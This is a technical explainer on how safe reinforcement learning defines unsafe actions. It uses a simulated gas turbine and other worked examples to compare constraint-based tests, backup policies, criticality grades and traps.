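# Defining safe actions in reinforcement learning by what a backup policy could still achieve

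## Background: actions, policies and backup policies

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts on its surroundings, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores over time. A failed attempt does almost no harm in a game or simulation, but it can destroy a gas turbine or a helicopter, so engineers need a test that identifies the actions an agent must not try. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have proposed several conflicting tests, which differ largely in how they treat what happens after the action and who is in control by then.

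### A turbine as a Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of the problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) presents a simple example, a simulated gas turbine. Operators want as much power as possible, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine.

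The *state* $s$ describes the current situation. Here it consists of two numbers, the fuel level $f$, between 0 and 1, and the humming $h$. The *action* $a$ is the agent's choice: lower the fuel by 0.05, keep it, or raise it by 0.05. A *transition* $(s, a, r, s')$ is one step from a state to the next, and the *reward* $r$ is the score for that step. Writing $f'$ and $h'$ for the values after the step, the simulation uses

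$$h' = \max\left(2f'h,\ \frac{f'}{5}\right), \qquad r = 4f'^2 - \left(\frac{h' - f'/5}{5}\right)^2.$$

The first term of the reward increases with power, and the second is a penalty for humming. The humming has a floor of $f'/5$. Above that floor, it grows when the fuel is above 0.5 and shrinks when the fuel is below 0.5. At $f = 0.50$ and $h = 1$, raising the fuel gives a reward of 1.17, and keeping it the same gives 0.97.

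"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The turbine has no randomness, but many MDPs do. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes a robot that collects empty cans in an office. If the robot searches with a low battery, it may find cans, or it may run out of power and need a rescue, which gives it a reward of −3.

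A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward matters, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 the distant future counts almost as much as the present. The *value function* $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on:

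$$Q^\pi(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_t \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a\right].$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the policy moves the fuel back to 0.50 and holds it there. In the starting state, keeping the fuel unchanged has a value of 9.68. Raising it has a value of 9.81, from a reward of 1.17 immediately and 0.96 at every later step, so raising is the better action under this policy.

Now suppose the policy keeps raising the fuel instead. The rewards are then 1.17, 1.38, 1.59, 1.76, 1.77, 1.30, −0.82, −8.96. Hans and colleagues count any reward below a *safety threshold* $\tau = -1$ as damage, so the eighth step damages the turbine. The state and the first action are the same in both cases. A definition of safety has to classify this *state-action pair* $(s, a)$ as safe or unsafe, and the label can depend on what follows.

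### Why random exploration is dangerous

An agent has to try actions to find out what they do, and the usual ways of choosing which to try involve chance. Under ε-greedy exploration, the agent takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. Boltzmann exploration draws every action at random, favouring those with higher estimated value. Hans and colleagues point out that either method carries some chance of a damaging transition.

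Trial and error is also a poor way to learn which states to avoid. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that an agent exploring at random must visit an undesirable state before it can label it undesirable. A helicopter that crashes while learning to hover cannot take off again on its own. For industrial plants, *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) lists consequences that include damaged equipment, regulatory breaches and instability that spreads through the system.

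The turbine example is worse because the rewards fall only after the turbine can no longer be saved. The fifth raise in a row earns 1.77, the highest reward of the run. Even if the controller cuts the fuel at every step after that, the humming keeps increasing and the rewards fall to 1.00, 0.04, −0.96 and then −1.71. Starting the cuts one step earlier would have saved the turbine. From the starting state, an agent that picks among the three actions with equal probability makes five raises in a row about once in 243 tries. That chance is not negligible for a plant controller that acts every three minutes, because it makes 480 choices a day.

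### Backup policies

One remedy is to add a second policy. The *task policy* $\pi$ is being trained to earn reward. The *backup policy* $\mu$ is a cautious policy that takes over when the system blocks the task policy's action. According to Hans and colleagues, the backup policy is meant to return the system to a known and safe part of the state space.

The toy turbine has a simple backup policy, which raises the fuel if it is at 0.4 or below and otherwise lowers it. If this policy takes over after the fourth raise in the run above, the lowest reward from then on is 0.29 and nothing breaks. If it takes over after the fifth raise, it fails. A good backup policy is therefore not enough without a way to decide when to use it.

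In plants that already run without machine learning, the existing controller can often serve as the backup policy. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a heating network in a research factory, with two combined heat and power units, a boiler and heat storage. Fixed rules on the plant's control computer normally run the network, and the trained agent overrides them every three minutes. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer store leaves its permitted range (45 to 85 °C during production), the fixed rules take over until the temperature is back in range.

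The old rule-based controller was also useful beyond emergencies. In simulation, the agent had lower operating costs than the rules and kept closer to the required supply temperature, but in three days of real operation the rules did better on both measures. The temperature shortfall was 3.5 K under the agent and 1.1 K under the rules, and costs were 8.6 and 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, respectively.

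In this factory, the rules take over only after the temperature has gone outside its limits. Heat moves slowly, so a late takeover can still be in time. This would fail on the toy turbine, where the reward is still excellent when damage becomes unavoidable. Google's system for cooling data centres, described in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), also checks actions in advance. The AI's chosen actions must satisfy a list of safety constraints, and the local control system then verifies them against its own list before carrying them out. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the on-site rules then take over. A definition of an unsafe action is meant for the check made before the action is carried out.

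A backup policy's origin matters less than what it can do. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) accepts a backup policy from any source, including classical control theory, rules of thumb and engineering practice. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) uses the conventional controllers of the process industry. If no trustworthy controller exists, engineers have to train one, and *RECREG* (2026) trains the backup policy alongside the task policy. A backup policy can also be called a fallback policy, recovery policy or safe policy. Reinforcement learning researchers also use "backup" in an unrelated sense, for an update that passes value estimates from later states to earlier ones.

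### Three questions behind every definition

A definition of an unsafe action has to specify which event counts as harm, who acts afterwards, and how to combine the possible outcomes when chance plays a part. Sorting definitions by these three choices helps show where two of them disagree about the same state-action pair. This is not a standard taxonomy. García and Fernández, for instance, group methods by whether they change the agent's objective or its way of exploring.

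Hans and colleagues define harm as a reward below a threshold $\tau$. This is convenient, but the turbine's reward combines power and humming. At a fuel level of 0.5, humming of 7.5 gives a reward of −1.19, which counts as harm. At a fuel level of 0.9, the same humming gives a reward of 1.10, which does not, because the extra power offsets the humming. If humming alone damages the turbine, the threshold should be on humming rather than on the reward.

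Many researchers therefore use a *cost signal*, a number separate from the reward that measures only harm. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) has costs for hitting obstacles, exceeding a speed limit and leaving a permitted region, among others. A *constraint violation* is any event the designer has marked as harm, whether by a forbidden state, a cost or a reward below $\tau$. *Guardian* (2025) uses an even simpler device, a function $g(s, a)$ that returns 1 if the action is permissible in that state and 0 otherwise.

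Folding harm into the reward as a penalty brings back the mixing problem. Suppose a shortcut earns a robot 2 extra points and carries a 1% chance of a collision, with a penalty of 100. The expected penalty is 1 point, so an agent that maximises expected return takes the shortcut. With a penalty of 300, it does not. The chance of a collision is the same in both cases, but the larger penalty gives harm more weight relative to reward. A separate cost signal lets the designer limit harm directly, as in the constrained problems that Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) collect in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Evaluators can also miss harm when return is high. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warns against comparing multi-agent methods by final return alone, since a method can get a higher return by draining the batteries of the drones it controls.

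*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes between two sets of states. The safe set contains the states that satisfy the constraints now, and the feasible set contains those from which a given policy will keep satisfying them. A state can be in the safe set but not the feasible set, and changing the policy changes the feasible set. For example, the turbine after four raises is in the feasible set of the backup policy, but not in that of a policy that keeps raising the fuel.

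The *continuation policy* is the policy assumed to act after the action being judged. It may be the task policy, the backup policy or the best possible policy, which Hans and colleagues use to grade states from safe to supercritical. The best possible policy gives the most lenient test, because it can avoid harm whenever the backup policy can, and may also avoid it when the backup policy cannot. But the best possible policy may be unknown, whereas the backup policy is available to run. Some researchers require the backup policy to do more than avoid harm. For example, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restricts actions so that the backup policy can still reach a designated safe region without a violation on the way.

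Actions with uncertain outcomes can be compared by their average result, by their worst case, or by whether the probability of a bad outcome stays under a limit. For the robot with the low battery, suppose that a search earns 2 points with probability 0.9 and ends in a rescue, scored −3, with probability 0.1, while waiting always earns 1 point. The search is better on average, because it earns 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 points. Waiting is better in the worst case, because it still earns 1 point, while the search scores −3. A rule that limits the probability of a rescue to 5% forbids the search, but a limit of 20% permits it.

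Choosing a policy by its expected return can mean accepting a much lower worst case for a slightly higher average. García and Fernández reproduce an example by Heger in which one policy's expected return is 1 point higher than another's, but its worst case is 266 points lower.

The main definitions differ as follows.

| Unsafe because | What counts as harm | Who acts afterwards | How outcomes combine |
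|---|---|---|---|
| the action violates a constraint | forbidden state, cost, or failed yes/no test | nobody, if the test covers one action; the task policy, if it covers a whole run | worst case, probability or average |
| no later behaviour can prevent harm | reward below $\tau$ | best possible policy | worst case |
| the worst reward to come is too low | lowest reward below $\tau$ | backup policy | worst case |
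| the backup policy would probably fail | constraint violation | backup policy, or a mix of task and backup policy | probability, sometimes discounted |
| the backup policy cannot return to safety | violation on the way, or no arrival in a known safe region | backup policy | worst case, or one predicted run |

### Sparse and noisy rewards

All of these tests need information about harm, and two properties of the reward affect how much of it an agent gets.

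A reward is *sparse* if it is the same, usually zero, at almost every step. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, measure sparsity by the share of transitions whose reward is higher than this base value. This measure excludes rare penalties, which a safety test has to detect.

A reward is *noisy* if it varies randomly around a mean when the same transition is repeated. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) models the observed reward as $\hat r = r(s, a) + \eta$, where the noise $\eta$ has mean zero and is independent of the states and actions so far. But real feedback often has systematic biases as well, according to *RLNVR* (2025).

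## Unsafe because a constraint is violated

Under the most direct definition, an action is unsafe if it breaks a rule the designer has written down. Some rules, such as "the humming must stay below 7.5", apply to one step. Others limit the total harm over a whole run, so they can be used to judge a policy but not a single action.

### Rules for one step and rules for a whole run

A *forbidden set* $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ contains the states that the system must never enter. A *binary cost* $c(s, a)$ is 1 if the action does harm and 0 otherwise. It can mark a combination as harmful, such as shifting into reverse at high speed, even when neither the speed nor the gear is forbidden alone. Hans and colleagues use a reward threshold $\tau$ and treat any transition with a reward below it as unsafe.

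All three can be used to judge a single action if its result is predictable. In the toy turbine, the prediction is exact because the state and action determine the next state and reward. When outcomes are partly random, the rule also needs a limit on the acceptable probability of harm.

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) limits the expected total cost of a run to a budget $d$. Wachi and colleagues say CMDPs are popular because total cost has the same mathematical form as return, so methods for estimating one also work for the other. A *chance constraint* requires the probability that a run ever enters the forbidden set to be at most $\delta$. In the table, $H$ is the length of a run and $\gamma_c$ is a discount factor for costs.

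| Rule | Passes if | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden set | $P(s' \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s, a) = 0$ | one action |
| Binary cost | $c(s, a) = 0$ | one action |
| Reward threshold | $P(r < \tau \mid s, a) = 0$ | one action |
| Chance constraint | $P_\pi(s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } t \le H) \le \delta$ | a policy |
| Cost budget (CMDP) | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma_c^t\, c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d$ | a policy |

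A cost budget doesn't determine whether a single action is safe, because that depends on the rest of the run. For example, ten seconds of speeding may be within budget if the policy drives slowly the rest of the time, but not if it speeds all day.

With a budget of zero, these differences disappear. Costs are never negative, so an expected total of zero means that harm has probability zero at every step. The rules differ once the designer tolerates some harm. Suppose each run has 100 steps, and two policies each average one step per run in the forbidden set. The first policy enters the set for one step in every run. The second spends all of one run in 100 inside the set and never enters it in the other 99. Both policies satisfy a budget of one expected unsafe step per run, but only the second satisfies a chance constraint that limits the probability of entering the set during a run to 5%.

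A tight enough budget can still enforce a chance constraint, because the probability of entering the set is never higher than the expected number of steps inside it. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) uses this to replace the probability with a sum that ordinary algorithms can optimise. For a 5% limit over 100 steps, the policy may average at most 0.05 steps per run in the forbidden set. This is stricter than necessary, since it rejects the second policy above, which enters the set in only 1% of runs.

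*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) extends a method for cost budgets to handle chance constraints directly, and uses it to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone. The paper proves that, with high probability, training exceeds the limit by no more than a bound set by estimation error, although the practical version of the method does not meet all the proof's assumptions.

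### How an average hides bad runs

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a budget of 25. A policy has zero cost in 90 of 100 runs and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its average cost is 10, which is within the budget, but one run in ten costs four times the budget.

They then measured how five standard algorithms behave in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, again with a budget of 25. In a navigation task with hazards, constrained policy optimization (CPO) had an average cost of 19, but the worst tenth of its runs averaged 139. It also made little progress on the task, with a return of 2.9. Three other algorithms had returns of about 25, but even their average costs, 47 to 52, were over the budget.

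Stricter constraints did not help on this task. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of constraints, including one that tracks the unspent budget as part of the state and one that penalises the predicted worst outcomes of each action. As the constraints tightened, the return fell towards zero, while the worst tenth of runs still had costs above about 130. In simulated running tasks, where the cost counts steps above a speed limit, several methods kept the worst tenth of runs within budget and still earned high returns. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that control of the worst runs depends on how often a policy can produce runs that are both safe and successful. However, at least one method succeeded on every running task and none succeeded on any navigation task, so other differences between the two kinds of task could also explain the results.

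A "high-probability" safety theorem may also bound only the average cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that, with high probability, every policy used during learning has an expected cost within the budget, but any single run may still exceed the budget.

### SafeAdapt's one-step test

A filter that blocks individual actions needs a rule from the top half of the table. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, use a strict one. Their labelling function is

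$$U(s, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(s' \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s, a) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An action with a one-in-a-million chance of entering the forbidden set gets the same label as an action that is certain to enter it. A state is *safety-critical* if at least one of its actions is labeled 1. The *safe action set* of a state contains every action labeled 0. In Frozen Lake, a grid world with holes in the ice, a square next to a hole is safety-critical, and its safe action set contains the moves that do not lead into the hole.

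SafeAdapt addresses a problem that arises when engineers retrain a safe policy for a new task. The new training can overwrite what the policy learned about the old hazards. The method prevents this in three steps:

1. It lists every safety-critical state of the old task with its safe actions.
2. It finds a box of parameter values around the original policy network. Everywhere in the box, the network's most probable action in each listed state is safe.
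3. It trains the network on the new task and, after each update, moves any parameter that has left the box back to the edge.

The second step relies on the fact that if a state has $M$ safe actions and their probabilities add up to more than $M/(M+1)$, the most probable action must be safe. At least one safe action then has a probability above $1/(M+1)$, while all the unsafe actions together have less than that. A lower total does not guarantee this. For example, if two safe actions have probabilities of 0.38 and 0.23 and an unsafe one has 0.39, the safe actions total 0.61, but the agent picks the unsafe one.

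Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with unrestricted retraining and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which discourages changes to important parameters. These are the averages over ten training runs on a 4×4 Frozen Lake, where the new task moves the holes:

| Method | Old task: critical states with a safe choice | Old task: safe runs | Old task: reward | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
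| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

In a second grid world, where the agent collects apples and must avoid poisoned ones, the two other methods chose unsafe actions in 7% of critical states. All their runs were still safe because they never reached those states. On an 8×8 Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt stayed safe on the old task but did slightly worse on the new one.

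The guarantee covers only the old task, so the agent can still fall into the new holes while it learns where they are. The guarantee also requires finitely many states and actions, and an agent that always takes its most probable action.

### The 2018 safety layer

Listing the safe actions is impossible when an action is a continuous quantity, such as a motor's force. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) corrects an unsafe action instead of refusing it. It adds a *safety layer* after the policy network that calculates the smallest change to the proposed action that will keep the next state within its limits.

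The layer works with a measured quantity $\bar c(s)$, such as a temperature, that must stay at or below a limit $C$. It predicts the next value with a model that is linear in the action:

$$\bar c(s') \approx \bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a.$$

A small neural network, trained in advance on random actions, supplies the sensitivities $g(s)$. If the task policy proposes $a_\pi$ and at most one limit is in play, the corrected action is

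$$a^* = a_\pi - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a_\pi - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right).$$

Suppose a ball is at position 0.88, the limit is 0.90, and each unit of velocity moves it 0.1 per step. The policy proposes a velocity of 0.5, which would take the ball to 0.93. Then $\lambda = 0.03/0.01 = 3$, so the layer reduces the velocity to 0.5 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.2, which takes the ball exactly to the limit. If the proposed action already meets the limit, $\lambda$ is zero and the layer doesn't change the action.

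Dalal and colleagues compared the safety layer with *reward shaping*, which penalizes the agent for coming within a set margin of a boundary. They used two tasks with a ball and two with a spaceship between walls, and repeated each ten times. Agents with the safety layer never violated a constraint during training. With reward shaping, a significant share of runs ended in a violation at all six margins they tried, and the best margin differed from task to task. The layer also sped up learning. Only the agents with the layer learned the spaceship tasks, because the others kept hitting walls before they found the target.

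These results depended on a margin inside the limits. The ball could move between 0 and 1, but the layer began to correct it once it left the range 0.1 to 0.9, which left room for inertia. Dalal and colleagues say their approach suits physical systems whose actions have fairly short-term consequences.

### Harm that comes after the next step

The main objection to a one-step test is that it passes actions that cause harm later. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a pedestrian 45 m ahead. Its brakes reduce its speed by 5 m/s every second, so it needs 40 m to stop. If the car brakes now, it stops 5 m short of the pedestrian. If it coasts for one second, it hits nobody in that second, so the test passes coasting. But the car is then 25 m from the pedestrian and still needs 40 m to stop. The test also passes braking in the next second, and rejects every action only in the second after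 that.

The fifth raise on the turbine has the same problem. It leaves the humming at 3.6, far below the limit of 7.5, but the turbine can no longer be saved. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state *irrecoverable* if it is not a violation but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. Hans and colleagues grade such states as supercritical. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has stumbled and can no longer avoid falling, but has not yet hit the ground.

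One reply is to add these states to the forbidden set. For the car, the designer would forbid every state in which the distance $x$ to the pedestrian is less than the stopping distance:

$$x < \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

where $v$ is the speed and $b$ is the braking rate. Coasting now fails the one-step test, because it leads to a state with 25 m of road and a stopping distance of 40 m. Braking passes, because it leaves 27.5 m and a stopping distance of 22.5 m.

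This works because every state outside the enlarged set has at least one action that keeps the agent outside it. An agent that always chooses such an action will always have another available. SafeAdapt assumes this property by requiring a safe action in every safety-critical state. This rules out cases like the car's, where the last state before the collision has none.

A fixed margin is too strict at some speeds and too loose at others. If the designer forbids all distances below 40 m, the rule blocks a car at 10 m/s that needs only 10 m to stop, but lets a car at 30 m/s get as close as 40 m when it needs 90 m. The designer also has to know how the system moves to set the margin. On a wet road with a braking rate of 4 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs 50 m to stop, so at 45 m it is already too late to brake, yet the rule for a dry road would still accept that state. For this reason, Thomas and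 colleagues ask the engineer to mark only the violations themselves, and use a learned model of the dynamics to identify the irrecoverable states.

The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. It is hard to compute for systems with more complicated motion than a braking car. The usual methods divide the state space into a grid, but according to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025), a grid of any finite resolution may classify unsafe states as safe. The paper's own method errs toward classifying states as unsafe. Random disturbances add another difficulty. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) requires a policy that avoids failure with probability 1, so no state would qualify if every action carried even a tiny fixed chance of failure.

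### A penalty inside the reward

A designer can also leave all actions available and subtract a penalty from the reward when the system fails. If the penalty is large enough, a policy that maximises return should avoid failures, including those several steps ahead, without a separate filter.

Thomas and colleagues derive a simple bound on the penalty. They assume that a violation follows within $H^*$ steps once it is unavoidable, and that the agent then receives $-C$ at every step forever. An unsafe action can earn at most the highest reward $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps before the penalties begin. A safe action can lead to the lowest reward $r_{\min}$ forever, but no worse. The safe action is always better if

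$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the penalty must exceed 0.69 if failure takes at most 5 steps, and 193 if it can take 50. Slower failures need larger penalties because later penalties are discounted more. In simulated walking and running tasks, an algorithm based on this bound had far fewer violations than several earlier methods at a similar return, but it did not eliminate them.

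Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a stronger result for a single penalty $p$ at the moment of failure. There is a finite threshold $p^*$ above which every optimal policy avoids failure whenever that is possible. These policies also earn as much as the best policy under an explicit safety constraint, so raising the penalty further costs nothing in theory. In continuous time, where a reward at time $t$ has weight $e^{-t/k}$, the threshold is

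$$p^* = (kR - V_{\min})\, e^{T_f/k} - kR.$$

Here $R$ is the highest reward available once failure is unavoidable, $T_f$ is the longest time failure can then take to occur, and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value among states from which a safe policy still exists.

The paper's example is a robot on a shelf of length 1. The robot loses 1 point per unit of time on the shelf and gains 1 point per unit of time while falling, so jumping scores better unless hitting the ground is penalized. It can also drive to the far end at a speed of 0.2, where the losses stop. With a discount rate of $k = 1$, jumping scores worse than driving only if the penalty exceeds 4.4 for a fall lasting 1 unit of time, or 39 for a fall lasting 3.

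The proof assumes that the state and action fully determine the next state, that rewards are bounded, and that failure occurs within a fixed time once it becomes unavoidable. The system must also start in a state from which it can still avoid failure. If some risk is unavoidable, Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to make the policy worse at its task.

Penalties are also a poor way to enforce a risk budget above zero. In the earlier example of a shortcut with a 1% chance of collision, the robot always takes the shortcut if the penalty is below 200 and never does if it is above 200. At exactly 200 the two routes are equally good, so nothing in the reward makes the robot take the shortcut one time in ten, even if the budget allows that. Paternain and colleagues add that weights chosen by hand have no simple relation to the probability of harm, and that large ones can produce a policy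 that is safe only because it never attempts the task. In *ROSARL* (2023), the agent instead estimates the penalty during training.

The theorem is compatible with the failure of reward shaping in the safety-layer experiments. It describes the policy after successful training, whereas Dalal and colleagues counted violations while the agents were still learning about the penalties. Rare failures give an agent little to learn from. There is also no proof that a finite penalty is enough when a neural network approximates the values. Such a network can spread the low value of a doomed state to nearby safe states, or the high value of a safe state to nearby doomed ones.

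## Unsafe because no later behaviour can prevent harm

Enlarging the forbidden set fixes the one-step test only if the designer already knows which states are doomed. Hans and colleagues define those states without listing them, by classifying each state and action according to whether any policy could still guarantee that no harm follows.

### The four grades

The definitions start with the transition. A transition $(s, a, r, s')$ is *fatal* if its reward $r$ is below the safety threshold $\tau$. The other grades build on this one, from top to bottom and from left to right:

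| Grade | A state has this grade if | An action has this grade in state $s$ if |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | (not used for states) | it leads to a fatal transition with positive probability |
| Supercritical | no policy starting there can guarantee that no fatal transition will ever occur | it leads to a supercritical state with positive probability |
| Critical | it is not supercritical, but at least one of its actions is supercritical or fatal | it is neither fatal nor supercritical, but leads to a critical state with positive probability |
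| Safe | it is neither critical nor supercritical | it is neither fatal, supercritical nor critical |

A state is critical if one wrong action there can make harm unavoidable, and safe if no single action can. A *safe policy* takes only safe actions in safe states, and brings the system from any critical state to a safe one in a finite number of non-fatal transitions. Hans and colleagues call a problem safely explorable if a safe policy exists and exploration starts in a safe state.

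Under the wording "no policy can guarantee", a state can be supercritical even if harm can probably be avoided. For example, a state is supercritical if the best policy from it causes damage with probability 0.001 and otherwise runs forever without harm. "No policy can guarantee safety" means the same as "every policy ends in harm" only if the state and action fully determine what happens next.

*Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) makes nearly the same distinction, between viable and irrecoverable states. The word "safe" can be confusing here, because in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, as in viability theory generally, it describes any state that is not itself a failure, so a supercritical state can be "safe".

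### One state of the turbine

The simulated turbine from the background section is a benchmark called BurnSim. Above its floor, the humming is multiplied at each step by twice the new fuel level. A reward below $\tau = -1$ counts as damage. If an action would take the fuel level below 0, or to 1 or above, the fuel level stays the same.

At a fuel level of 0.6 and humming of 4.5, the three actions get three different grades:

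| Action | New fuel | New humming | Reward | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 0.55 | 4.95 | 0.273 | safe |
| Keep | 0.60 | 5.40 | 0.325 | critical |
| Increase | 0.65 | 5.85 | 0.381 | supercritical |

The reward ranks the actions in exactly the wrong order. "Increase" earns the highest reward, but all nine possible choices of the next two actions end in a reward below −1. Even the best choice, cutting the fuel twice, gives rewards of −0.46 and −1.11. Damage therefore occurs by the third reward, counting the one for "increase".

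After "keep", a single mistake can make harm unavoidable. If the controller starts cutting the fuel at once, no later reward falls below −0.37. If it raises the fuel instead, the humming reaches 7.02 and the next reward is at best −1.32.

"Decrease" leads to a state where harm can still be avoided after any of the three actions. Even if the controller then raises the fuel by mistake, the humming is 5.94 and there is still time to cut the fuel. If the controller makes a second mistake in a row by not cutting it, harm to the turbine becomes unavoidable.

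These grades depend on the threshold $\tau$. A controller that cuts the fuel at every step after "increase" never gets a reward below −1.33, so with $\tau = -1.4$ the same action would not be supercritical.

A filter based on these grades could block only fatal and supercritical actions, or it could block critical ones as well. In the state above, the first filter permits "decrease" and "keep", and the second permits only "decrease". The first is enough if whatever chooses the next action makes no mistakes, while the second allows for one mistake.

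The distinction between safe and critical states can cause difficulty because it depends on the worst available action. On a two-lane road with steady traffic, a driver can always steer into an oncoming car. Every state therefore has a fatal action, which makes every state critical and none safe. Under the two conditions above, the problem is not safely explorable, even though a competent driver could go on forever without a crash. BurnSim avoids this difficulty because the fuel changes by only 0.05 at a time. The distinction between critical and supercritical states also avoids it, since that distinction depends on the best policy.

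### Allowing a small risk

Randomness causes a different problem. If every action carries even a tiny fixed chance of damage, every state is supercritical, just as the viability kernel would exclude every state. A filter then cannot use the grades to choose between actions.

The obvious repair is to tolerate some risk. Hans and colleagues define harm by the reward, but *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) contrasts this with earlier work by Geibel, who measured risk as the probability of entering an error state. Combining that probability with the best possible policy gives the *maximal probabilistic safe set*. A state-action pair belongs to it if

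$$\inf_\pi P_\pi\left(\text{a violation ever occurs} \mid s, a\right) < \varepsilon,$$

where the infimum is the lowest risk that any later policy can achieve or approach. *A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2019) traces the idea to work by Abate and colleagues in control theory. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) brought it into reinforcement learning, and *RECREG* uses it to describe the largest set of states and actions that its backup policy could hope to make safe.

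With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a state whose best policy has a 0.001 chance of damage is acceptable. But the tolerance doesn't help with a risk that recurs at every step. Over an endless run, even a one-in-a-million chance per step makes damage certain, so no state is acceptable for any $\varepsilon$ below 1.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* models noise with no upper bound, which it says rules out statements about an infinite future. It therefore defines a state as viable if some policy avoids failure for $T$ steps with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For a controller that acts 480 times a day, a one-in-a-million risk of failure per step adds up to 0.05% over a day and 16% over a year. With $\delta = 1\%$, the plant it controls is viable for a day but not for a year.

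A short horizon can also leave out the harm completely. With $T = 2$, "increase" counts as safe in the BurnSim state above, because the damage comes with the third reward.

### Traps

Learning theory defines another kind of irreversible mistake using *regret*, the gap between what the best policy would be expected to earn and what the agent earns. When an agent learns successfully, its regret grows more slowly than time, so its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a *trap* as a state that, once entered, makes regret grow in proportion to time, whatever the agent does.

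Kosoy makes this precise with the value that is still attainable in the long run:

$$V^0(s) = \lim_{\gamma \to 1} (1 - \gamma) \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \gamma^n R(s_n) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

The factor $1 - \gamma$ turns the sum into a weighted average. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the weight on any finite stretch of rewards goes to zero, so only permanent effects remain. $Q^0(s, a)$ is the same quantity when the agent takes action $a$ first. An action avoids traps if its $Q^0$ is the highest available in that state; otherwise, it enters one.

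In Kosoy's example, an agent earns 1 at every step as long as it chooses action $a$. If it ever chooses $b$, it moves to a state where it earns 0 forever. So $Q^0$ is 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, which makes $b$ a trap. With $\tau = -1$, neither action ever produces a fatal transition, so both are safe under Hans and colleagues' definitions.

The three definitions disagree in both directions. In this table, a wrecked turbine gives one reward below $\tau$ and then 0 forever:

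| Action | Hans and colleagues | Failure risk below 1% | Kosoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Increase" in the BurnSim state above | supercritical | no | avoids traps |
| With low humming, jam the fuel valve at 0.3 for good | safe | yes | trap |
| Take a single 0.1% risk of wrecking the turbine, when a harmless action earns as much | fatal | yes | trap |
| Take a single 5% risk of wrecking the turbine, for a lasting gain large enough to outweigh it | fatal | no | avoids traps |

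The result in the first row arises because the simulation has no broken state. If the controller keeps cutting the fuel after "increase", three rewards fall below −1, the humming dies down, and the controller can then earn as much reward as before. A real turbine might be damaged beyond repair by then. To make the trap test useful here, the designer would have to add a wrecked state that the turbine can't leave.

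The jammed valve is the opposite case. At a fuel level of 0.3, the turbine settles at a reward of 0.36 per step, compared with 1 for a turbine held at 0.5. Nothing breaks, so a definition based on damage would not classify this case as unsafe.

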